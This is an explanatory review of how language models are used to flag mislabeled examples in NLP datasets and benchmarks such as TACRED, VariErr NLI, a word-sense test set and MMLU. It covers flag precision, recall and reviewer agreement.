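The linguists changed fewer than one in ten labels in the control sample, where the models had done well, so strictness alone does not explain why they changed about half of the flagged labels. Even if every change to the control sentences was a reviewer's mistake, subtracting the control rate and rescaling, as before, still gives a precision of about 45% on the test set. But the reviewers agreed with each other somewhat less on the flagged sentences, so their error rate there was probably higher.

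The control sample can't show how many wrong labels went unflagged, because it contains only easy sentences and nobody reviewed the sentences that 11 to 24 models got wrong. It is also unrepresentative because it includes similar numbers of sentences from each relation. In the test set, 95% of the control sentences had a relation, compared with about 20% of all TACRED sentences.

A year later, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, criticised the flagged sample as small and biased, and had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset. The new labels differed from the old ones on 23.9% of the sentences they kept. Alt and colleagues' flagging found wrong labels on 6.2% of the test set. Its recall was more than nine-tenths if the base error rate is 6.7%, as the dataset makers' own check implies, but about a quarter if the rate is 23.9%.

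Much of this gap comes from a change of standard, as many of the 23.9% are wrong only under rules that the original workers never had. Stoica and colleagues rewrote several definitions that their workers found confusing. An organisation's "headquarters" relation now covers any city where it has a branch. A new "identity" relation covers pairs such as "Holly" and "her" in a sentence about Holly's jewellery, and such sentences make up nearly 10% of TACRED. The two teams also differ on a man described as "a native of Potomac". Alt and colleagues' reviewers recorded Potomac as both his birthplace and his residence, while the new rules allow only the birthplace.

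Correcting the labels raised the average F1 score of the 49 models from 62.1 to 70.1. The average was very unlikely to fall, because most of the corrections were to sentences that the models had been marked wrong on. But Alt and colleagues also tested four models that had not been used to choose the sentences, and these gained between 7.0 and 7.9 points. Those gains are better evidence that the old labels had lowered scores, although the four models probably make many of the same mistakes as the 49.

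### Checking whether a text fits its source

Nahum and colleagues replaced the trained classifiers with language models that worked from instructions alone, so their method, unlike confident learning, requires no training on the dataset. The models' general training may have included the datasets, but a model that had memorised a wrong label would tend to repeat it, which would hide the error rather than produce a false flag.

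The study uses four datasets from TRUE, a collection that converts different language tasks into judging whether a generated text is factually consistent with a source text. MNBM contains machine-written summaries of news articles. BEGIN contains chatbot replies that should be based on a passage from Wikipedia. VitaminC pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia's revision history, and most of its labels come from the people who wrote the claims. PAWS contains pairs of similar sentences, made by swapping words or by translating a sentence into another language and back. Each pair is labeled by whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

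Nahum and colleagues ran each of their four models with each of the four prompts, asking for a 1 if the text was consistent and a 0 if it was not, and recorded the probability of the answer. GPT-4 and PaLM2 did best, so the main results use only the average of these two models' eight probabilities. An average above 0.5 counts as "consistent", and the confidence is the average probability of the chosen label.

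In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label is "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the models. In a PAWS item, one sentence describes a man born "with his twin Charles", and the other describes him as born "with his twin father Charles". The sentences are wrongly labeled as matching, and the models gave that label a probability of 0.04.

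The two authors who served as experts reviewed every disagreement in a random sample of 160 texts per dataset, regardless of how confident the models were. They worked blind, but presumably knew that the models and the original label conflicted on these texts. They agreed on 75.7% of the items at first and 93.2% after discussion. Of the judgements that changed, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had spotted a discrepancy that the other had missed.

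| Dataset | Models disagree with label | Estimated error rate | Lower bound | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 28% |

The error rate is the number of labels that the experts rejected, divided by 160. In BEGIN, for example, the models disagreed with 55 labels and the experts rejected 34 of them, which is 21% of the sample. The lower bound accounts for chance in which labels were sampled. For BEGIN, it is roughly the lowest error rate in the full dataset that would give a sample of 160 at least a 2.5% chance of containing 34 or more errors. The calculation also adjusts for the share of the dataset that was sampled. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

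The bound covers only sampling error. The true error rates could be higher, because nobody checked the roughly 460 texts on which the models agreed with the label. They could also be lower, because the same two people may have rejected some correct labels, and there was no control sample to measure how often. If they rejected one in ten correct labels, the precision for PAWS would fall from 28% to about 20%, and its error rate from 6% to about 4%.

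Across the four datasets, the experts rejected about 84 of 182 disputed labels, or 46%. The percentage is approximate because the paper elsewhere gives the number of texts the experts annotated as 222. It is close to the percentage in TACRED, although the models and task were different.

### What confidence adds

The models' confidence separates correct flags from false ones much better than disagreement alone. Nahum and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five groups by model confidence: 50–65%, 65–80%, 80–95%, 95–99% and above 99%. Precision rose with confidence, and more than two-thirds of the labels flagged with over 95% confidence were wrong. In the top group, the experts agreed with the models significantly more often than with the original labels.

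The results for the lower groups appear only in a chart, but the totals allow a rough estimate. If the five groups are about the same size, about 73 of the 182 disagreements lie above 95%, and at least 49 of those labels were wrong. At most 35 of the other 109 labels were then wrong, a precision of no more than about a third. A team that reviewed only the disagreements above 95% would therefore read 40% of the disputed texts and find nearly 60% of the errors, or slightly more.

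Nahum and colleagues found the same trend when they looked at each model separately, but it was clear for Llama 3 and weak for Mistral. A 95% threshold may therefore mean something quite different on one model than on another. Averaging over more models and prompts improved the flags and made the results steadier.

They repeated the test on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that both crowd workers and experts had scored from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency. They treated the crowd's median score as the label to check, and flagged it only when it differed from the models' score by more than one point, because counting smaller gaps would have flagged over half of the dataset. The experts' scores were closer to the models' than to the crowd's at every level of confidence, and this happened more often as confidence rose. The experts had given their scores before the study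 began, so the flags could not have influenced them. However, the crowd's scores were almost unrelated to the experts', so it was easy for the models to match the experts more closely than the crowd did.

### Scores and rankings after correction

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against the original and the corrected labels. They ranked the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "consistent" to a randomly chosen consistent text than to a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Results for six of the nine are below.

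| Model | ROC AUC, original → corrected | Accuracy, original → corrected | Rank, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 3 → 1 |
| NLI model | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 1 → 2 |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.83 | 4 → 4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 7 → 6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 2 → 8 |

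The method itself accounts for part of the gains of GPT-4 and PaLM2. A label could change only if the average of these two models disagreed with it, so every correction changed the pair's answer from wrong to right. If both models shared a wrong answer with the original label, the label stayed and their answer still counted as correct. The gain of about ten points in accuracy is therefore best read as an upper estimate. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were not used to flag labels, but they may make many of the same mistakes.

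DeBERTa-v3's fall is more informative. This smaller model had trained on other texts from the same datasets, with their original labels. Of the texts whose labels the experts changed, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 called only 36% consistent, about the same share as among the other texts. It had apparently learned the original annotators' tendency to call too many texts inconsistent. The NLI model, a version of DeBERTa first trained on related tasks, no longer ranked first by ROC AUC but still had the highest accuracy on the corrected labels.

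If the flagged labels are wrong, flipping or removing them should improve training. Nahum and colleagues did this to the training data without human review and retrained the NLI model. Its ROC AUC on the corrected test set rose by up to 4%, and the gain was larger when they changed only labels flagged with high confidence. Flipping or removing the same number of labels at random did not help. This comparison partly substitutes for a control sample, although the test labels depend partly on the same language models.

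### Experts, crowd workers and models

The study also compares the models with new crowd workers, who labelled 400 of the texts. Three workers judged each text and had to explain their answers. The researchers rejected nearly half of the submissions, often because the explanation was empty or copied, and had other workers redo them. Even so, the workers agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. Asking untrained workers like these to review flagged texts would have revealed very little about the labels.

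The researchers set only minimal entry requirements for crowd workers, so this result is weak evidence about trained ones. Workers who labelled more texts also tended to do better. But the workers cost $572, including two small pilots, while running GPT-4 and PaLM2 with all four prompts on all 640 texts cost less than $20.

Nahum and colleagues also note that GPT-4's and PaLM2's labels were each about as consistent across prompts as trained annotators' labels are with one another. This comparison is weak because one model's answers to four versions of a question are not independent judgments. Agreement among the four models was clearly lower.

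About 98 of the 182 disputed labels were right, so the original annotators were right slightly more often than the models on these examples. The models were useful for choosing which labels to check, but replacing every disputed label with the model's answer would have made the four test sets slightly less accurate overall.

### Arguments about the minimum wage

In a smaller study, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) tested language models on sentences from online comments about controversial topics. Crowd workers had labelled each sentence as an argument for a position, an argument against it, or no argument. The researchers took 200 sentences about the minimum wage and reviewed the 46 on which GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with the label.

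| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 31 | 35 |
| Model right, label wrong | 13 (42%) | 10 (29%) |
| Both wrong | 1 (3%) | 4 (11%) |
| Label right, model wrong | 17 (55%) | 21 (60%) |

In most of the disagreements, the label was right and the model was wrong. But flag precision, which counts every wrong label even if the model's answer was also wrong, was 45% for GPT-4o and 40% for o3-mini. That is about the same as the 46% in the factual-consistency study before any sorting by confidence. The text-classification results look worse mainly because all of their disagreements are being compared with only the most confident ones in the factual-consistency study.

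The evidence is also weaker because Pietroń and colleagues apparently reviewed the sentences themselves, and they describe neither blinding nor a control sample. They calculate that crediting the models for the annotators' errors would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91%, but they call this conclusion premature because nobody had checked the sentences where model and label agreed. The same objection applies to the corrected scores in the factual-consistency study.

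The reviewers sided with GPT-4o in more of its disagreements with the labels than with o3-mini, largely because GPT-4o chose "no argument" more often. They often accepted that answer because a sentence taken out of its discussion may not show which side the writer is on. But elsewhere in the paper, the researchers judged a similar case the opposite way. The crowd had labelled a sentence giving the cost of decommissioning a nuclear plant as an argument against nuclear energy. GPT-4 and Llama sometimes answered that it merely stated a fact, and the researchers counted this as a mistake. Some of the 13 labels they rejected in GPT-4o's favour may also depend on where a reader draws the line between a fact and an argument. Pietroń and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish their rules for such borderline sentences.

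## Language inference and word senses: errors or differences of opinion

The correct label for many items in natural language inference depends partly on the reader, as does whether a comment about the cost of a nuclear plant states a fact or makes an argument. The task is to decide how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

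In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, because the marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One reader may call this neutral, since the premise gives only the lowest price. Another may call it a contradiction, since something that sells for 5 cents doesn't sell for $5.

Collecting more votes does not settle such cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers label each of nearly 500 sentence pairs. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that the disagreement persisted as more ratings came in. In ChaosNLI, a later dataset with 100 votes per item, 72 people labeled one pair entailment, 25 neutral and 3 contradiction. The 25 probably include people with a sensible reading of the sentence, and the 3 may have clicked the wrong button, but the votes alone can't show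 this.

### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, designed a way to tell labelling errors from differences of opinion. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 ChaosNLI items from scratch. They could give an item more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, without the writers' names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

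A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. If at least one person still does, the label counts as a legitimate reading, even when the others disagree.

| Label | Given by | Explanation accepted by | Authors' own verdict | Verdict of the other annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | annotators 1 and 3 | all four | valid | valid |
| Contradiction | annotator 2 | annotators 3 and 4 | error | valid |
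| Entailment | annotator 4 | nobody | error | error |

The entailment label looks like a slip, which annotator 4 recognised on a second reading. The contradiction label is harder to judge, because annotator 2 withdrew it, perhaps after reading the arguments for neutral, but two of the other three found it reasonable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues still count it as an error.

The share of labels counted as errors depends heavily on the standard used. The annotators gave the 500 items 878 different labels, and when they later reviewed their own labels, they judged 129 (15%) to be errors. Requiring approval from at least two of the other three annotators instead raises the count to 236 (27%). Neither rate applies to ordinary datasets, because ChaosNLI includes only items on which the original annotators had disagreed.

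Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgements using two definitions of error and got opposite results for ambiguous items. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items when any departure from the consensus label counted as an error, but about a third lower when an error meant a label that the annotator later rejected. Annotators apparently stood by their readings of unclear sentences even when others read them differently. Part of the ninefold difference results from the method, though, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations.

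The evidence is mixed for their conclusion that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement better than a single shared truth does. Acceptance of an explanation varied about as much from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.97 on the model's scale) as from judge to judge (1.08), and there were only four judges. However, some annotators clearly rejected their own labels far more readily than others did, so a different group of four might have produced a quite different list of errors.

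### How well detectors find the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspect. Average precision summarises the whole ranking and is 100 if every error comes before every valid label.

| Ranking by | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
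| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7 | 18 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Approval by the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Two standard error detectors, Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology, train a small model on the labels and record the probability it gives each label during training. Datamaps averages these probabilities and treats a low average as a sign of error. Metadata Archaeology compares each label's record with those of labels already known to be right or wrong. Neither did much better than chance. GPT-4 nearly matched the best human ranking in the top 100 but did much worse further down. It also had an advantage over the standard detectors because it was given the annotators' explanations.

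Of the 54 valid labels in GPT-4's top 100, at least 43 came from items with more than one valid label. Its false alarms were therefore mostly readings that somebody had defended, and few were clear-cut labels. The standard detectors put more clear-cut labels in their top 100, between 18 and 30.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues got the best result when they ranked the labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them and used Datamaps to break ties, which raised average precision to 50.4. Evidently, a weak detector can still help when each item already has several votes.

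Newer open models have not matched GPT-4's score, though the set-up was different. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had four models write their own explanations for every possible label and then score them. The best, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an average precision of 26.8 and found 31 errors in its top 100, while the smallest models did little better than chance. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better, but there may be a limit to how much a better model can help. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 on four labelling tasks. GPT-5 made fewer errors of the kind specific to a model, but the rate of errors driven by the task itself changed by less than 1% on every task.

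Zuo and colleagues also tested the error labels by training two small models to predict how 100 people would vote on other ChaosNLI items. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn made the predictions worse. Removing the labels that a language model rejected improved F1 scores in every comparison, but in nearly all of them the predicted vote shares were further from the real ones than with no cleaning. One possible explanation is that some withdrawn labels, like "contradiction" for the preprints, reflect readings that many other people share.

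### Word senses: 363 flags and three lexicographers

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Researchers usually take the senses from WordNet, a lexical database that draws very fine distinctions. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in a test set of 4,917 words that other researchers had already corrected once.

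The researchers ran GPT-5.5 in eight variants and flagged a word when at least six disagreed with its label. This flagged 363 words, or 7% of the test set. Requiring only five would have added 59. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed every flagged word independently. A sense became the new label if at least two of them chose it, and the researchers removed the word if no two agreed or if at least two said they could not answer.

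| Outcome | Words | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| New label | 211 | 58% |
| Original label upheld | 96 | 26% |
| Removed, no two reviewers agreed | 29 | 8% |
| Removed, at least two could not answer | 27 | 7% |

Some of the new labels correct plain mistakes. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the old label for "study" was the activity of studying, but the next sentence mentions a report, and all three lexicographers chose the written document. Some of the removed words had no correct option. For example, one sentence expresses a wish that political leaders were mute, but the only available sense of "mute" was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

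Other cases are matters of opinion. In a sentence about a court ruling that found "no evidence" that passion had driven the jury, two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and the third chose the legal one. Only 124 verdicts were unanimous in all, so at most 124 of the 211 new labels were unanimous and at least 87 were decided two to one. If only unanimous changes counted as errors, the flag precision would be at most 34%, not 58%.

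The lexicographers did not see which sense was the old label or which the models preferred, but the review tool highlighted senses that either an earlier annotation or the models had marked as plausible. Philippov and colleagues did not measure whether this highlighting influenced the choices. They also had no control sample. Instead, they counted how often five other model families all rejected an unreviewed label, which happened for 16 of 4,554 words. Because this count includes only labels that all five rejected, it is weak evidence of how many wrong labels the flags missed.

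### Testing new labels by training on them

Philippov and colleagues also had models relabel SemCor, the 226,036-word collection that most systems for this task train on. GPT-5.5 disagreed with 21.3% of the labels, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 21.9%. Nobody reviewed these roughly 48,000 changes. Comparing them with another set of human labels would have raised the same question of whose reading was right.

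The researchers instead retrained three older systems, BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, on the new labels and changed nothing else. They then tested the systems on words that people had labelled. If the new labels were worse than the old ones, accuracy should have fallen.

| System | Original test labels, before → after | Corrected test labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 |
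| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 |

These results use GPT-5.5's labels, and Gemma's labels gave similar gains. The corrected test labels used here come from the earlier correction, so they don't include the lexicographers' verdicts.

The models picked the most common sense less often, and its share of SemCor's labels fell from 73.7% to 68.1%. The gain in accuracy therefore did not come from favoring that sense, which would raise accuracy on most test sets. Accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on words used in a less common sense and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest.

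This is good evidence that the new labels are better for training on average, but it can't show which of the 48,000 old labels were wrong. Some of the gain may come from consistency, since a single model probably distinguishes two similar senses the same way each time, which makes the distinction easier for a system to learn. GPT-5.5's training data may also have included the public test sets, in which case it may have learned some of their conventions.

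### Cohen's kappa and what a flag means

On tasks like these, a flag may reflect only a difference in interpretation, and so may a panel's rejection of the reference label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agree with people less on tasks where people agree less with one another. Flags will therefore tend to fall on ambiguous items. To interpret the panel's verdicts, readers need to know how often its members agree with each other and with the reference.

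Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who answer at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers each decide whether to keep or reject 100 flagged labels:

| | B keeps | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 40 | 10 |
| A rejects | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 70 labels. A keeps 50% of the labels and B keeps 60%, so if their choices were unrelated they would both keep 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and both reject 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

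κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa can be very low even when reviewers mostly agree. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had pairs of medical experts check 114 passages from chatbot answers for factual errors. Most of the passages were included because earlier annotators, or an annotator and an AI judge, had disagreed about them. Both experts found an error in 90 passages, neither did in 2, and they disagreed on 22, so they agreed 81% of the time. But 89% of the experts' verdicts were "error", and at that rate two people would agree about 80% of the time by chance, so Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.05.

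The same can happen to any panel that sees only flagged items. If the flags are good, nearly every verdict is "reject", and readers can't use kappa to tell careful reviewers from people who reject everything. Mixing in a control sample helps too, because it gives the reviewers labels to accept. A study should also publish the counts behind its kappa so readers can see how lopsided the verdicts were.

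The three lexicographers were choosing among many senses, so they were less likely to agree by chance. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the flagged words. Their kappa, in a version for three or more people, was 0.54. A stricter correction that accounts for how few senses some words have lowered it to 0.43. Pairs of lexicographers agreed on 47% to 59% of the words.

On the 307 words that stayed in the test set, a lexicographer matched a colleague 60% of the time. The published counts imply that the old label matched an individual lexicographer between 21% and 51% of the time. So although 58% of the labels changed, the old labels were worse than a second lexicographer's would have been, but perhaps not by much. The 60% is slightly inflated because the test set excludes words on which no two lexicographers agreed.

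Much of the disagreement was about very fine distinctions. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses into broader concepts, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 35.5% to 63.1% and kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Merging senses at random to the same degree would have produced nearly half of that rise in kappa. The old errors also look less serious after merging. The corrections raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points with the fine senses but by only 1.3 with the broad ones, so many corrections apparently replaced one sense with a similar one.

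### One label, several labels or a distribution

If people legitimately disagree, one remedy is to store their disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that scored systems entirely on how well they predicted people's judgements, with no single correct answer. One of its measures adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of votes. On the ChaosNLI pair with votes of 72, 25 and 3, a model that is certain of entailment is off by 0.28 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.56. A model that predicts 60%, 35% and 5% is off by 0.24, although both models would get full marks against the majority label.

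However, a distribution of raw votes includes mistakes as well as legitimate readings. In VariErr, it would have included 129 labels that the annotators who gave them no longer defended. One way to reduce this problem without a second round of questions is to look for votes that are unusual for the person who cast them, since these are more likely to be inconsistencies than real differences of opinion. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, proposes a measure based on this idea.

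A simpler remedy is to accept any label that survives validation and flag only answers outside that set. This would remove most of GPT-4's false alarms on VariErr, but it would also make the test easier. VariErr items have an average of 1.5 valid labels out of three, so a model guessing at random would be right half the time instead of a third of the time.

A single label is easiest to justify when people would agree if they looked carefully. Chew and colleagues suggest checking this first. If some items are hard for everyone but the annotators otherwise behave alike, they consider a single label reasonable, and the effort should go into making the items and instructions clearer. If the same annotators consistently interpret items differently, they recommend keeping the separate judgements. The disputed answers in VQA v2 and ambiguous keys in medical exams should get the same check.

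A single label also makes it easier to rank models and to trace why each answer counts as right. Philippov and colleagues therefore chose a single label, but they also published every lexicographer's choice and written reasons, so anyone who prefers a distribution of labels can build one for the 363 reviewed words.

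## MMLU: twelve models that all reject the answer key

Exam questions leave less room for interpretation than word senses do, because the examiner meant one option to be right. However, many of MMLU's questions were corrupted between the exam and the dataset. Students collected its 14,042 test questions from free online sources, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, and the dataset's creators left little record of how they arrived at the answer keys.

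### What the experts found

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many MMLU questions have errors. Its dataset, MMLU-Redux, contains 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, and 14 reviewers checked all 5,700 by hand. They first decided whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key gave that option. They looked for the question's original source or, if they couldn't find it, for evidence in textbooks and on official websites. They made the final decision themselves, even when they had found a source.

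No model helped to choose these questions, so the verdicts are a useful, though imperfect, independent check on flags. The reviewers were among the paper's authors, they could see the key, and 14 people can't be specialists in 57 subjects. Gema and colleagues measured agreement in five error-prone subjects, where the kappa for whether a question was flawed at all ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

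They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have a fault, but in most of these the key is not simply wrong.

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one right option | 1.54% |
| Wrong key, another option is right | 1.42% |
| No right option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The faults are also unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, while nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had none. Of the 107 wrong keys the reviewers found in the whole sample, 54 were in virology (33) and college chemistry (21).

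Such clusters suggest that something went wrong with whole batches of questions. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect the keys were scrambled when someone extracted them from a textbook. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines, and part of the question ended up as option A while option D disappeared. Other faults have no such explanation, such as a formal logic key that lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing.

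Faulty questions limit how high models can score in virology. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the whole subject, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound questions in the sample. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place on the whole subject to a tie for first on the sound questions, although its lead over models at 91% is only one correct answer.

Flag precision rises with the base error rate, so the same rule should be much more precise in virology than in philosophy. A single precision figure for MMLU as a whole averages across subjects.

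### Sixty-nine unanimous disagreements

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested how well agreement among current models finds wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their preprint of 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They counted a question as disputed when all twelve models chose the same option and the key listed a different one. This rule flagged 69 questions, or 1.3%.

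Of the 69 questions, 63 have a verdict and six remain unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer.

One of the disputed questions asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

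GDP measures what a country produces, and economists usually add it up from spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Suppose a household pays $1,000 for the system. Consumption rises by $1,000, but so do imports, so net exports (X − M) fall by $1,000. The two changes cancel and GDP stays where it was, which makes sense because nobody in the United States produced anything extra. Whoever wrote the key probably noticed the fall in net exports and forgot the matching rise in consumption.

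If an American shop keeps part of the price, that part counts as American output and GDP rises slightly. GDP would be lower only compared with a case where the household bought an American-made system, and the question, as EconoTimes summarises it, does not include that comparison. So the key is wrong by the ordinary rules of national accounting, and readers can check this without trusting the models or the paper.

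### Who rejected the keys

The 63 verdicts come from two different groups of people.

| Who rejected the key | Disputed questions | Key wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux's reviewers | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Yue and Vance | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| Total | 69 | 63 | 6 |

Between 63 and 69 of the 69 flagged keys are wrong, depending on the six unresolved ones, so flag precision is between 91% and 100%. The models' own answer is right on 61 to 67 of the 69 flags (88% to 97%).

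The first row of the table is stronger evidence than the second because MMLU-Redux's reviewers rejected those 34 keys two years earlier, without knowing how the twelve models would answer. Counting only the keys they rejected as errors gives a precision of 34/69, or 49%. This is a lower bound, since it treats the other 35 keys as correct, but it is still about 31 times the rate of those reviewers' corrections in the whole set (85 in 5,406, or 1.6%).

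Any figure above 49% depends on the authors' judgement. They knew the keys were disputed, and EconoTimes mentions no control sample. Of the 35 keys they examined, they rejected 29 and upheld none. They may be right, because the rule is very strict, but a panel that rejects keys too readily would produce the same result.

MMLU-Redux's reviewers had probably checked most of the other 35 questions and accepted their keys. EconoTimes describes these questions as not covered by the earlier work, which could also mean that the reviewers never looked at them. But a random draw of 5,406 questions from the whole of MMLU would contain only about 41 of the 107 wrong keys in MMLU-Redux, and this set contains 85 corrected ones, so Yue and Vance probably worked mainly with questions that the reviewers had already checked.

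If so, most of the 29 verdicts overrule an earlier human one. The reviewers may have accepted plausible but wrong keys because they could see them, or the authors may have deferred to twelve models that agreed. The trade question supports the first explanation. Its key is wrong, yet MMLU-Redux records no wrong keys among its 100 questions on high-school macroeconomics, where a question like this would belong. One example can't settle the other 28, but it suggests that MMLU-Redux's 1.42% is too low.

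### The wrong keys that unanimity misses

The rule's high precision comes with low recall. The twelve models unanimously rejected 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, a recall of 40%. With only 85 cases, sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. Song and Park's flags also missed more than half of the flawed questions in their small test.

Adding the authors' 29 corrections to the count would give 63 out of 114, or 55%. That figure is too high because the 29 include only errors that the rule had caught. The total omits any other wrong keys that the reviewers overlooked and the models did not unanimously reject.

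A single model that agrees with the key is enough to prevent a flag. If each of the twelve models correctly answers 93% of the questions with wrong keys, and their errors are independent, all twelve will be right on only 0.93¹², or 42%, of those questions. Real models tend to make errors on the same questions, so their average accuracy could be somewhat lower and still produce the observed 40%. So the rule can miss most wrong keys even when every model is good at the subject, and adding models can only lower its recall.

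The dissenting model may have found the question hard. A question with a wrong key can be as difficult as any other, and models that don't know the answer will pick different options. Some wrong keys are also common misconceptions, which at least one of the twelve models may share.

A model may also have memorised the answer key. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used web searches and an AI judge to look for exam questions online, and found copies of 45% of its MMLU sample. A model trained on a page with the wrong key may repeat the error, much as ImageNet classifiers repeat the labels they learned from.

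Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the original key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. But most of the faulty questions in those subjects had more than one right answer (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), and a model can match the key on such a question without having seen it. Only three of the 31 had wrong keys. Virology is a better test because it had 33 wrong keys. The 2024 models scored no more than 60% in virology, and they would have scored far higher if they had memorised the keys. Memorisation was therefore probably not widespread in that subject, although an error would be hidden if even one of the twelve models had memorised the wrong key.

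The 40% recall may also overstate how well the rule would work on a new exam. MMLU-Redux has been public since 2024 and suggests corrections for many of the wrong keys. If some of the twelve models trained on it, they would reject those 85 keys more often than wrong keys that nobody has corrected yet.

Asking a model directly whether a question is sound had the opposite strengths in 2024. When Gema and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus passages retrieved from the web, it caught 84% of the faulty questions, but its F1 score was only 28 out of 100, so most of its flags must have been false alarms. Current models would surely do better. A team could combine the two methods by correcting the unanimous cases first and then, if it has reviewers to spare, using an AI judge to look for more.

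### Missing together and agreeing together

Requiring all the models to agree on the same answer against the key is much stricter than a failure screen, which ignores what they answer instead. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more than 12,000 questions and up to ten options each. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions. They all chose the same option on only one of these, and 36 of the 37 agreed on six others. In six of these seven cases, the key was wrong or there was more than one right answer.

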